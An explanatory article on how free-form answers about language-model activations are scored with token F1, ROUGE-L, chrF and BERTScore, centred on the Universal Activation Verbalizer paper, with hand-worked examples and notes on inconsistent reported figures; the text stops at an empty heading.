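# Scoring natural-language answers about model activations with ROUGE-L, BERTScore, token F1 and chrF

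## How a generated answer about an activation is scored

At every layer, a large language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long vector of numbers called an activation. Whatever the model writes next depends on these vectors, but people cannot read them directly. Activation verbalization is one way to interpret them. Researchers give a language model an activation and a question in plain English, and the model writes an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes such natural-language readouts among the methods of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal mechanisms of neural networks relate to their behaviour.

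Researchers often grade a free-form answer by how closely it resembles a reference answer, which a person or model has written beforehand and which counts as correct. Token F1, ROUGE-L and chrF count shared words or characters, while BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to them. Zhao and colleagues (2026) report all four for their method, UAV, in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. When UAV answered 1,500 questions about activations from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the averages were 0.263 for token F1, 0.254 for ROUGE-L, 0.261 for chrF and 0.344 for BERTScore. Whether these scores are good, and what they measure, depends a lot on where the questions and reference answers came from.

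### One question from start to finish

One passage in the UAV test set reads "Bacqueville is a commune in the Eure department in Normandy in northern France." Researchers first run this passage, the source text, through the donor model, the model whose activations they want to describe, and save the activation from one layer at one token position. By default, Zhao and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the donor and save a vector of 4,096 numbers from layer 27. Each position in this type of model draws on the tokens before it, so an activation from the end of the sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

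The verbalizer then receives the activation and the question "What country is this place located in?", but not the sentence about Bacqueville. UAV passes the activation's 4,096 numbers through an adapter, a trainable network of about 241 million parameters, which converts them into 64 vectors in the format that the decoder (the text-generating part of the verbalizer) uses for ordinary words. These vectors, called "soft tokens", go before the question, and the decoder has learned to interpret them. The decoder, Qwen3-4B by default, then writes an answer, which is the prediction.

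Each metric compares two strings, the prediction and the reference answer, and returns a score. It does not use the activation or the source text. The reference answer here is "France". A prediction of "France" gets full marks on every metric, while "Belgium" gets zero on the metrics that count shared words. "It is in northern France" scores between the two, although it is just as correct as "France". The figures above are averages of 1,500 such scores.

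### The methods under comparison

Zhao and colleagues compare UAV with four earlier methods, two of which need no training. In Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), the researcher writes a prompt containing a placeholder, inserts the activation there, and lets the model continue the text. SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) works on the same principle. In the UAV comparison, the Patchscopes prompt has one placeholder and the SelfIE prompt has five.

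LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt) adds training by fine-tuning a model to answer questions about activations. The training data consists of conversations in which a chat assistant follows a system prompt (its standing instructions), and questions about those instructions. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) keeps this approach and broadens the training data to roughly a million examples, adding yes/no classification questions and a task in which the model predicts the tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from. The resulting models, called Activation Oracles, scale the activation to the length of the vector at the placeholder and add it to that vector, whereas LatentQA replaces the vector.

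In the UAV comparison, all four of these methods use the same model as donor and as verbalizer. UAV instead uses a separate adapter for each donor, so one decoder can handle activations from Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen models. Zhao and colleagues first train the adapter to reconstruct the source text from the activation. They then train the adapter and a LoRA, a comparatively small set of extra weights in the decoder, to answer questions. In adapter-only transfer, a variant that needs less training, they reuse a LoRA trained on one donor and train only a new adapter for the next.

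Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their own adapted versions of LatentQA and Activation Oracles but ran Patchscopes and SelfIE without training. Any score that depends on wording will favour a method that has learned the expected length and style of an answer. An untrained model that writes "This seems to refer to a place somewhere in France" will score lower than a trained one that writes "France", even if both got the same information out of the activation. Some of the large gap between the trained and untrained methods in the UAV results is therefore probably due to format, though how much can't be determined from the averages alone.

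### The test set and its reference answers

The 1,500 test questions come from 15 sources, 100 from each. Seven are types of Wikipedia entry: people, places, events, organizations, creative works, concepts, and a generic category for the rest. The other eight are news items, film reviews, three collections of tweets, scientific abstracts, the opening messages of chatbot conversations, and a set of short control texts from earlier work on verbalization. Zhao and colleagues cut longer texts down to their opening, so no passage is longer than 64 tokens, or a sentence or two. The sorting is a bit rough. The paper's examples include the 1960 South Carolina Senate election as a "person" and the online streamer Adin Ross as an "event".

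The Wikipedia passages supply 700 fact questions, each about a single attribute, like the one about Bacqueville. The other sources supply 593 comprehension questions and 207 gist questions. One comprehension question is about the film review fragment "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002". The question is what overall evaluation the fragment expresses about the film, and the reference answer is the fragment with "It" in front. Each gist question is a request for a summary, in one of 51 interchangeable phrasings such as "What is the main idea of this text?", and the reference answer is a one-sentence paraphrase of the passage.

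Another language model, Qwen3-14B, was given the passages and wrote about 950,000 question–answer pairs for training. Zhao and colleagues do not separately describe how the test references were written. Qwen3-14B almost certainly wrote those too, because they say it wrote all their question–answer pairs, and their counts of those pairs include the rows they set aside for evaluation. The paper describes no human check of the references.

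The instructions given to Qwen3-14B affect the scores. A fact question may not name its subject (hence "this place"), run beyond 15 words, or quote four or more consecutive words of the passage. These rules make it harder to answer from the question alone. For sources that come with a label (positive or negative for the film reviews), Qwen3-14B received the label as a hint but was instructed not to repeat it or use a close synonym, and to express the answer in concrete phrases from the passage instead. This was meant to keep a verbalizer from getting by with a handful of memorized labels, but it also means that "very positive", which most people would accept as an answer to the question about the Korean film, has no word in common with the reference.

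Qwen3-14B wrote the references, and most of UAV's decoders are also Qwen models. In a test of decoder size on Llama activations, Qwen3-14B had the best scores on all four metrics (ROUGE-L 0.296, against 0.274 for Qwen3-4B). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, which is plausible. Similarity between the decoder's usual phrasing and that of the references may also contribute, though every decoder could have learned that phrasing from so many training pairs. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't include a large decoder from another family.

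The main results also need some care because their column headings don't match the question types. The columns "Classification", "Fact" and "Gist" group the questions by source. The paper's per-source averages reproduce the column averages under the following grouping:

| Column in the main results | Sources | Fact questions | Comprehension questions | Gist questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
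| Classification | news, film reviews, tweets | 0 | 371 | 129 |
| Fact | Wikipedia | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Gist | abstracts, chatbot messages, control texts | 0 | 222 | 78 |

Only about a quarter of the questions in the "Gist" column are gist questions, and most gist questions are under "Classification". For Qwen3-4B, UAV has a ROUGE-L of 0.273 and a BERTScore of 0.323 in the "Gist" column. Zhao and colleagues report results for the 207 actual gist questions in an appendix, where UAV's scores are 0.204 and 0.247. Gist is UAV's weakest question type on BERTScore by a wide margin, although from the main table alone UAV appears to summarize about as well as it does anything else.

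### Why not just count correct answers?

The obvious alternative is exact match, which gives one point if the prediction is identical to the reference and zero otherwise. It works tolerably for an answer like "France" but fails for one like "northern France". For a one-sentence summary it would almost always give zero, because two good summaries of the same passage hardly ever use identical wording. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, requires someone to decide what counts as correct, which is easy only when there is a short list of possible answers.

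Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing tasks whose answers are easy to judge. In one, the donor is a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without stating it, and the Activation Oracle's answer is scored on whether it names the word. Its accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that looks inside the model. For a task with more open-ended answers, in which the oracle has to describe how fine-tuning changed a model, they used a grading rubric where two points out of five mean that the answer identifies the right subject area.

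Zhao and colleagues wanted to know what an open question can recover from an activation. Open questions can have many right answers, so they used a similarity score, which gives partial credit. The score takes little compute, anyone can recompute it, and it requires judgment only in producing the reference. For some sources, they could have reported accuracy instead. The film reviews, for example, have labels, so a yes/no question about sentiment would have been simple to mark.

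Qwen3-14B wrote the reference answer, "France", from the sentence about Bacqueville. It had no access to Llama's layer 27 and no information about how Llama processed the sentence. The reference therefore describes the source text, and a similarity score measures agreement with Qwen3-14B's summary of that text. If the verbalizer answers "Belgium", it may have misread the activation, or the activation may not contain the country. The score is the same in both cases. A correct answer is also ambiguous, because a decoder can sometimes guess from the question, and it takes control experiments to find out how often.

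The secret-word task shows the opposite problem. The verbalizer has to find a word in the activations that is absent from the text the donor reads. If Qwen3-14B had written the reference from that text, the reference would not include the word, and a verbalizer that named it would lose points. Zhao and colleagues describe UAV's answers as a readout of what is recoverable from a representation, and explicitly not as a causal or mechanistic explanation of the donor.

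### Earlier uses of similarity scores

Researchers were comparing descriptions of model parts with reference texts before anyone verbalized single activations in this way. For example, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) introduced MILAN, a system that labels neurons in vision models. For about 20,000 neurons and similar units, the team collected the image regions that activated each one most strongly, and three people per unit described what those regions had in common. The team then used BERTScore to compare MILAN's descriptions of held-out neurons with the human ones. Across four networks, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, while NetDissect, an older method that can output only a single concept label, scored between 0.21 and 0.25. The team called this comparison a sanity check and did not treat it as direct evidence that the descriptions were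 useful or reliable. They tested usefulness separately, for instance by using the descriptions to find and remove neurons that made a classifier less robust.

A year later, *DeViL* (2023) presented a method for translating vision features into text and tested it on the same human annotations. The average BERTScores were 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for the captioning system ClipCap and 0.382 for DeViL. A difference of 0.001 is weak evidence that DeViL is better than ClipCap, so that claim depended on the other language metrics, which separated the two more clearly.

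These references are more closely tied to the model than those in the UAV test set. The annotators described images that made a particular neuron respond, so the neuron's behaviour determined which images they saw. In the UAV test set, the donor does not affect the reference, so a reference such as "France" would be the same for Llama, Gemma, or a donor with random weights.

For language models, similarity to a reference has always been a secondary test of such descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list it as one of five families of evaluation and note that it requires a concept that researchers already know or can easily label. Studies usually measure it as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two whole texts, and some use it only as a sanity check. The most widespread automated test is simulation, which Bills and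 colleagues introduced in 2023. A second language model reads the description of a neuron and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token of a new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. The test is demanding, and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that reached 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf also point out that a high score may partly reflect the skill of the simulating model.

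Simulation works because a description such as "responds to legal clauses" can be used to predict activations on texts that nobody has tried yet, whereas an answer such as "France" is about one activation from one sentence and gives no basis for predicting others.

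## Token F1, ROUGE-L and chrF: counting shared words and characters

Token F1, ROUGE-L and chrF all split the prediction and the reference answer into small units, count the units they have in common, and convert the count into a score between 0 and 1. The units are words for token F1 and ROUGE-L, and short runs of characters for chrF. Scoring programs usually clean up the text before counting, for instance by lowercasing it or removing punctuation. Many UAV reference answers are only one or two words long, and for those the clean-up can matter as much as the choice of metric.

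### Precision, recall and the weight β

Precision (P) is the share of the prediction's units that also occur in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's units that also occur in the prediction. A rambling answer that happens to include the whole reference has perfect recall and low precision, and a very short answer often has the opposite. An F-score combines the two:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

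The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 they count equally, and the formula becomes the harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), known as F1. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values, so an answer scores well only if both are high. With β = 2, recall has twice the weight of precision. As β grows, the score approaches plain recall.

For β = 1 there is a shortcut that makes most of these scores easy to work out by hand:

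F1 = 2 × shared units / (units in the prediction + units in the reference)

For the question about Bacqueville, the reference is "France" and a verbalizer might answer "It is in northern France". The texts share one word, the prediction has five and the reference has one, so token F1 is 2 × 1 / (5 + 1) = 0.333. Recall is perfect, so the whole loss comes from the four extra words.

### Token F1

Token F1 became a standard measure through SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2016. Every answer in SQuAD is a stretch of words copied from a Wikipedia passage. If a system picks a stretch that starts a word too early or ends a word too late, token F1 gives it partial credit for the overlap. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, Zhao and colleagues cite the SQuAD protocol as the source of their token F1.

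The SQuAD scoring script converts both texts to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and splits the rest at the spaces. It then counts shared words regardless of their order. If a word is repeated, the number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the two texts, so a prediction of "France France France" has one match with the reference "France", and its precision is one third. The score is the F1 of precision and recall.

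Counting shared words suits activation verbalization less well than it suits SQuAD. A SQuAD system can copy the exact wording from the passage, whereas a verbalizer has to produce the wording from an activation. SQuAD's evaluation questions also have several reference answers from different people, and the script keeps the best score. The UAV test set has one reference per question, so a correct answer that is worded differently has no other reference to match.

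### ROUGE-L

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE-L and three related measures in *ROUGE* (2004) to compare automatic summaries with summaries written by people. ROUGE stands for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation". The "L" refers to the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The words don't have to be next to each other.

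One of UAV's better answers shows how this works. The question was what significant decision the European Union had made about Turkey. The reference was "The European Union agreed to open membership talks with Turkey", and the prediction was "The European Union decided to open formal talks with Turkey". Both have ten words. Their longest common subsequence, "The European Union to open talks with Turkey", has eight, so precision and recall are both 0.8, matching the ROUGE-L score of 0.800 that Zhao and colleagues report.

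A program finds the length of the longest common subsequence by filling in a table with a row for each word of the reference and a column for each word of the prediction. Each cell holds the length for the words up to that point in both texts. If the row's word and the column's word match, the cell's value is one more than the value diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise, the program copies the larger of the values directly above and to the left. The bottom right cell holds the length for the full texts.

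When ROUGE-L and token F1 use the same clean-up and β = 1, they differ only in that ROUGE-L takes word order into account. Suppose the reference is "Syria left Lebanon" and the prediction is "Lebanon left Syria". All three words match, so token F1 is 1.0. No two of them appear in the same order in both texts, so the longest common subsequence is one word long and ROUGE-L is 0.333. The lower score is clearly more appropriate here. But ROUGE-L also penalizes harmless rearrangements. If the reference is "Normandy, in northern France" and the prediction is "northern France, in Normandy", token F1 is again 1.0 but ROUGE-L is 0.5, although the meaning hasn't changed.

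Every word in a common subsequence is also a shared word, so with identical clean-up and β = 1, ROUGE-L can equal token F1 but never exceed it. This helps to work out how Zhao and colleagues computed their scores.

The original emphasis on recall made sense for summaries with a length limit, because a system couldn't raise its recall by writing more. From 2005 the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarization evaluations, used the recall versions of two other ROUGE measures. F1 later became the usual choice, though according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices for generated text, this had no empirical motivation. Recall alone would be a poor choice for a verbalizer, which has no strict length limit, because an answer that listed every country in Europe would have perfect recall on "France".

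### Two UAV answers worked by hand

Zhao and colleagues give the general formula for ROUGE-L but don't specify β or describe the clean-up. Two of their published examples let readers infer most of it.

In the first example, the source text describes an old name for part of Nishinari-ku, a ward of Osaka ("ku" means ward). The question is which part of Osaka the place is in. The reference is "Nishinari-ku", and UAV's prediction is "the Kita-ku district". Kita-ku is a different ward, so the answer is wrong, but its ROUGE-L score is 0.333.

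The score depends on how the program handles the hyphen. If it replaces hyphens with spaces, the reference becomes "nishinari ku" and the prediction becomes "the kita ku district". They share the word "ku", so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2 × 1 / (4 + 2) = 0.333. The SQuAD clean-up deletes the hyphen instead, which gives "nishinariku" and "kitaku district". These have no word in common, so token F1 is 0.

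In the second example, the question is what type of church the Diocese of Nagoya in Japan is. The reference is "a Latin Church diocese of the Catholic Church". UAV's prediction, "Catholic church", is less specific but reasonable. Both words appear in the same order in the eight-word reference, so precision is 1, recall is 2/8, and ROUGE-L is 2 × 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.400, which again matches the published score. The SQuAD clean-up removes "a" and "the" from the reference, leaving six words, so token F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.5.

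Cleaning up the text differently gives different scores. Word order makes no difference in either example, so each row of the following table applies to both token F1 and ROUGE-L with β = 1.

| Clean-up | "the Kita-ku district" (wrong) | "Catholic church" (reasonable) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower case, split at hyphens, keep articles | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| The same, but keep capitals | 0.333 | 0.200 |
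| The same as the first row, but remove articles | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| The same as the first row, but keep hyphenated words whole | 0 | 0.400 |
| SQuAD: lower case, delete hyphens and articles | 0 | 0.500 |

Only the first row reproduces both published ROUGE-L scores. It also matches the default behaviour of rouge-score, a popular Python package, so Zhao and colleagues may well have used that package or software built on it. Neither example shows whether they also used stemming, which reduces words to their stems, because no match in either depends on a word ending.

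β also has to be 1. With β = 2 and the same clean-up, the wrong answer, "the Kita-ku district", would score 0.417, and the reasonable one, "Catholic church", would score 0.294. The wrong answer would score higher because it covers half of a two-word reference, while "Catholic church" covers a quarter of an eight-word one.

Token F1 scores have been published only as averages, not for single answers. On the 700 fact questions about Qwen3-4B activations, UAV averages 0.233 on ROUGE-L and 0.229 on token F1. Since ROUGE-L can't exceed token F1 under a shared clean-up when β = 1, Zhao and colleagues must have prepared the text differently for the two metrics. The SQuAD clean-up would explain this, because with it, articles and parts of hyphenated names that occur in both texts add to ROUGE-L but not to token F1. In the answer about Turkey, for example, removing "the" from both sentences leaves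 seven shared words out of nine, so token F1 would be 0.778, compared with a ROUGE-L of 0.800.

The SQuAD clean-up gives the better result for Kita-ku, but it can also give a worse one. If UAV had answered "Nishinari ward", ROUGE-L would have been 0.5, but token F1 would have been 0 because removing the hyphen turns "Nishinari-ku" into "nishinariku", which doesn't match "nishinari".

### chrF: runs of characters

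Maja Popović proposed chrF in 2015 for machine translation. It compares character n-grams, which are runs of n characters. The word "France" contains the 2-grams "Fr", "ra", "an", "nc" and "ce". For each length from one to six, a program counts the shared n-grams and calculates a precision and a recall. It then averages the six precisions and the six recalls, and combines the two averages in the F-score formula with β = 2. The usual programs leave out spaces, so an n-gram can continue from one word into the next, but they keep capitals and punctuation.

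For the prediction "Catholic church" and its eight-word reference, the counts are as follows.

| Length of run | Shared | In the prediction | In the reference | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 38 | 1.000 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 37 | 0.923 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 36 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 35 | 0.636 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 34 | 0.500 | 0.147 |
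| 6 | 3 | 9 | 33 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| Average | | | | 0.690 | 0.230 |

With β = 2, these averages give a chrF of 0.266. Most of the missing precision is due to a single letter. UAV's answer has "church" with a lowercase "c" where the reference has a capital, so any run of characters that includes this letter may not match the reference. Converting both texts to lower case first would raise precision to 1 at every length and the score to 0.373.

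The score is also low because β = 2 lowers the scores of short answers. With β = 1 it would be 0.345. The effect is reversed for long answers. "It is in northern France" contains every character run of "France", so its recall is perfect. Its chrF is 0.543, compared with 0.333 on token F1 and ROUGE-L. A verbalizer that answers short factual questions in full sentences therefore loses less on chrF than on the word-based metrics.

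Character runs are useful mainly because they give credit for words that are almost the same. If the reference is "Australian" and the prediction is "Australia", token F1 and ROUGE-L are both 0, while chrF is 0.884. But spelling is only loosely related to meaning, so "Austrian" would still score 0.423 against the same reference. "The Kita-ku district" scores 0.196, partly for the run "-ku" and partly for letters that "district" and "Nishinari" share. Most pairs of English words have at least a few letters in common, so chrF is rarely exactly zero, even for an unrelated answer.

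Very short references also complicate scoring. One reference in the UAV test set is the single word "Derby", which has five letters and so contains no run of six. A program can leave that length out of the average, as the widely used package sacreBLEU does by default, or count it as zero. If it counts as zero, even an exact match would score only 0.833.

### Where the settings of chrF come from

The choice of β = 2 and the idea of adding words are both based on comparisons with human ratings of translations. *CHRF++* (Popović, 2017) used machine translations from the 2015 and 2016 Conference on Machine Translation, from six languages into English and from English into Russian. People had rated the quality of each translated sentence. Popović computed different n-gram scores for the same sentences and measured how well each score correlated with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

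The average correlation of chrF was 0.562 with β = 1 and 0.574 with both β = 2 and β = 3. Popović chose 2 because 3 brought no improvement and heavy weight on recall can have side effects. Another team tuning a translation system with chrF had gone back to β = 1 because β = 3 made the system's sentences too long. Researchers who use chrF to choose between versions of a verbalizer could likewise end up with one that gives overly long answers.

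Popović also tested each n-gram length separately. Runs of three or four characters had the highest correlation, 0.579, and single characters had the lowest among the character runs, 0.431. The correlation was 0.537 for single words and 0.531 for pairs of words, but only 0.414 for runs of four words. A score based on runs of one to four words was often too low for translations that people had rated highly. Plain chrF seemed to have the opposite problem to a lesser degree, with some scores that were perhaps too high.

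Combining character and word matches helped a little. chrF++, which adds single words and word pairs to the six lengths of character runs, had an average correlation of 0.585. chrF+, which adds only single words, averaged 0.583. Popović did not think there was enough data to choose between them, and chrF+ did slightly better for translation into Russian.

These differences are small, and they come from full sentences. A translation and its reference usually have about the same length and content, which limits how much precision and recall can differ. But in the UAV test set, a one-word reference may be paired with a twenty-word prediction. Whether β = 2 is still the best choice there is an open question, and the translation ratings are little help in answering it.

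### chrF or chrF++?

Zhao and colleagues define chrF++ when describing their metrics, but most of their results columns are labeled "chrF". Only a few places, such as an appendix table on adapter designs, use the label "chrF++". The two versions give different scores for the same answer. Popović observed that adding words lowered the scores overall, as one would expect, since a whole word is harder to match than a few characters.

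The formula for chrF++ in the UAV paper is also unusual. Popović gives equal weight to every n-gram length, six for characters and two for words, so words make up a quarter of the average. Zhao and colleagues instead average the character and word values separately and then take the mean of the two, which gives words half the weight.

The difference is easy to see for "Catholic church". With capitals kept, one of the prediction's two words matches a word in the reference, so precision for single words is 1/2 and recall is 1/8. The only word pair doesn't match. The three possible scores are:

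| Version | Share of the average that comes from words | Score for "Catholic church" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chrF | none | 0.266 |
| chrF++ as Popović defines it | one quarter | 0.218 |
| chrF++ by the formula in the UAV paper | one half | 0.170 |

Zhao and colleagues cite Popović's paper and describe their settings as standard, so the formula may just be a mistake in the write-up, and ordinary software may have computed the actual scores. Standard software can compute either chrF or chrF++, though, so neither this nor the averages show which one is in the "chrF" columns. This matters little for comparisons within a column, provided that Zhao and colleagues used one setting throughout, but it matters a good deal when comparing UAV's 0.261 with a chrF score from elsewhere.

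UAV's default design appears under both headings, but its scores probably don't resolve the question. With Llama activations and the Qwen3-4B decoder, it has a "chrF" of 0.281 in the main comparisons and a "chrF++" of 0.306 in the appendix table on adapter designs. For the same answers, chrF++ should normally be lower than chrF. Token F1 also differs, at 0.284 in the main comparisons and 0.321 in the appendix table, which suggests that the two results come from different answers or different scoring settings.

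That discrepancy is one of several. Zhao and colleagues report token F1 for their adapter designs in both the body of the paper and the appendix, and most of the values disagree. For the eight entries that use a simple feed-forward adapter, the scores in the body are lower by 0.010 to 0.012. The body scores may be ROUGE-L scores under the wrong heading, because the table's top heading reads "ROUGE-L" and the gap is about the same as that between UAV's ROUGE-L and token F1 in the main comparisons. But a wrong heading can't explain the larger gap of 0.037 for the default design, which uses an attention-based adapter.

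The conflict changes which adapter ranks higher. The best feed-forward adapter beats the default design on token F1 in the body of the paper, 0.296 to 0.284, but loses in the appendix, 0.308 to 0.321. These token F1 scores therefore can't support a claim about which adapter is better. Zhao and colleagues justify their choice of default mainly by its validation loss (prediction error on held-out training-style data), BERTScore and moderate size, so their argument doesn't depend on the conflicting numbers.

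### Software and settings

Two papers may use the same name for a metric but compute it differently. *CiteBench* (2022), which introduces a benchmark for generating text about cited scientific papers, reports an example from reimplementing earlier systems. Replacing the Hugging Face implementation of ROUGE with files2rouge, a package used in an earlier study, raised ROUGE-L and the single-word measure ROUGE-1 by about three points out of 100 for the same outputs. The main cause was that files2rouge applies stemming by default and the Hugging Face implementation does not. Differences in how the packages split text into words and whether they drop very common words also affected the scores.

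Stemming would noticeably change the scores of many UAV answers. One reference in the test set is "Mortaza dismissing Sachin Tendulkar with the first ball of the day in Chittagong". Suppose a verbalizer answered "Mortaza dismissed Sachin Tendulkar". Without stemming, three words match and ROUGE-L is 2 × 3 / (4 + 13) = 0.353. A stemmer reduces "dismissing" and "dismissed" to "dismiss", which adds a fourth match and raises the score to 0.471.

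Three points out of 100 correspond to 0.03 on the scale that Zhao and colleagues use. For activations from Qwen3-4B, UAV's average ROUGE-L is 0.019 higher than LatentQA's. Zhao and colleagues evaluated both methods under the same protocol, so the gap is unlikely to come from a difference between packages. If the two scores had come from separate papers, a gap of that size would mean very little unless both papers had used the same software and settings.

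Stemming also depends on the language. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) scored German summaries with version 0.1.2 of rouge-score, replaced its default stemmer with a German one, and reported both facts so that others could reproduce the scores. The paper's own attempts to reproduce other people's results mostly failed, often with scores far from the published ones, although the model weights were publicly available. It mentions the variety of ROUGE implementations as one possible source of differences.

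According to Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page for translation software, a digit after "chrF" gives the value of β, so "chrF2" means chrF with β = 2. The page also lists sacreBLEU's default settings, which are runs of up to six characters, β = 2 and no conversion to lower case. Converting to lower case raises the score for "Catholic church" from 0.266 to 0.373.

Punctuation can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues print some short reference answers with a full stop ("France.") and others without one ("Westfield Group"). Token F1 and ROUGE-L ignore the full stop, at least with the clean-ups described above, but the usual chrF programs count it as a character. If the reference is "France." and the prediction is "France", recall falls at every n-gram length, and chrF is 0.776 instead of 1. Untrained methods such as SelfIE, which haven't learned the expected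 answer format, could lose points on chrF just for omitting the full stop.

Popović's script computes two kinds of overall score for a test set. Macro-averaging scores each text and takes the mean, so a one-word answer has as much influence as a long sentence. Micro-averaging pools the counts from all texts and computes a single score, so long answers have more influence. Zhao and colleagues report the mean over individual examples, which is macro-averaging. Their pooled score could be quite different, because 700 of their 1,500 questions have short factual answers.

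## BERTScore: comparing words by their embeddings

Token F1 and ROUGE-L give no credit for synonyms, and chrF gives some only if their spelling is similar. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) illustrates this with the reference "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" means almost the same thing, but only one of its four words matches, so its token F1 is 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" means something else but scores higher, at 0.444, because it shares two words with the reference.

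BERTScore also combines a precision and a recall into an F1, but it matches words by the similarity of their embeddings instead of requiring them to be identical, so "imported" can get most of the credit that an exact match with "foreign" would.

### The computation

BERTScore runs the prediction and the reference separately through an embedding model such as BERT or RoBERTa, a language model used to represent text rather than generate it. The model splits each text into tokens and produces a vector for each one. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "left" has a different vector in "Syria left Lebanon" than in "the left bank". These vectors are also activations, but they come from the scoring model and carry no information about the donor.

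Every layer of the embedding model produces its own set of vectors, and BERTScore uses only one layer. Zhang and colleagues used translation data from 2016 to choose the best layer for each model they tested.

The program then calculates the cosine between every token in the prediction and every token in the reference. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a prediction with m tokens x and a reference with n tokens y, the formulas are:

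P = (1/m) × the sum, over all tokens x, of the highest cosine between x and any y

R = (1/n) × the sum, over all tokens y, of the highest cosine between y and any x

The final score, F, is the F1 of these two values.

Suppose the reference is "Syria left Lebanon" and the prediction is "Syrian troops withdrew". The cosines in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Prediction | Syria | left | Lebanon | Best match |
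| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syrian | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| troops | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| withdrew | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Best match | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | |

Precision is the average of the right-hand column, (0.90 + 0.50 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.733. Recall is the average of the bottom row, (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.767. Together they give an F1 of 0.750. Token F1 and ROUGE-L would both be 0, because the texts have no word in common.

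The prediction doesn't mention Lebanon. A missing word adds nothing in token F1, but in BERTScore "Lebanon" adds 0.60 to the recall sum because "Syrian" is somewhat similar to it. "Syrian" is also the best match for "Syria", and it can be used twice because the matching is greedy, so each token takes its best counterpart even if another token has already used it. If each word could be used only once, "Lebanon" would have to pair with "troops", and the average of the three pairs would be 0.727.

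Word order affects BERTScore only through the embeddings. With fixed word vectors, "Lebanon left Syria" would get a perfect score against "Syria left Lebanon", as it does on token F1. With contextual vectors, "Syria" gets a slightly different vector in each sentence because it is the subject of one and the object of the other, so the score falls below 1. The size of the drop depends on the embedding model.

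### Giving rare words more weight

In the basic version, "the" counts as much as "Lebanon". Zhang and colleagues also describe an optional weighting by inverse document frequency (idf), which turns precision and recall into weighted averages. A token's idf is the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it. Among 1,500 references, a token that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.69, and one that occurs in a single reference has a weight of 7.31.

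Weighting the words mainly helps answers that put a short fact into a full sentence. Suppose the reference is "France" and the prediction is "It is in northern France". Each predicted word can only match "France", so suppose the cosines are 0.4 for "It", "is" and "in", 0.6 for "northern" and 0.9 for "France". Unweighted precision is 0.54. If the first three words each have a weight of 1, "northern" has 5 and "France" has 6, precision rises to 0.69. Recall is 0.9 with or without the weights, so F1 rises from 0.675 to 0.778.

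The weights come from the reference answers, so they are the same for every method on a given test set. A different test set would produce different weights, so the same prediction and reference could get a different score.

### Baseline rescaling and negative scores

Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScores fall within a much narrower range. They suggest this may be due to how embedding models arrange their vectors. Even unrelated sentences can score fairly high, which makes the raw numbers hard to interpret.

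Their solution is to measure what unrelated text scores and call that zero. For each language and embedding model, they paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, until they had a million pairs. The average BERTScore of these pairs is the baseline, b. The rescaled score should be 0 when the raw score F equals b, and 1 when F equals 1. The straight line through these two points has a slope of 1 / (1 − b), which gives:

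rescaled score = (F − b) / (1 − b)

If b were 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 would become 0.5, and a raw score of 0.7 would become −0.5. Any raw score below the baseline becomes negative.

This explains how SelfIE can average −0.343 on the fact questions in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. With Qwen3-4B as the donor, Patchscopes averages −0.340 on the same questions and UAV averages 0.374. A negative score means that the two texts are less similar, by this measure, than two random sentences from the web, not that the answer states the opposite of the reference.

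Scoring below random text is not as bad as it sounds, because many fact references are only one or two words long. In a pair of ordinary sentences, each word has many possible matches, and the sentences usually share a few common words. When a long answer is compared with a very short reference, most of its words have no good match, so precision falls. This probably explains much of SelfIE's score. In the "Classification" column, where the references are mostly sentences, SelfIE averages −0.064, much closer to the baseline.

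The BERTScore values in the UAV paper are almost certainly rescaled, although the paper gives only the basic formulas and doesn't mention rescaling or name the embedding model. A raw average of −0.343 would mean that even the best-matching words typically had vectors pointing in substantially different directions, which is hard to believe across 700 questions.

### Converting back to the raw scale

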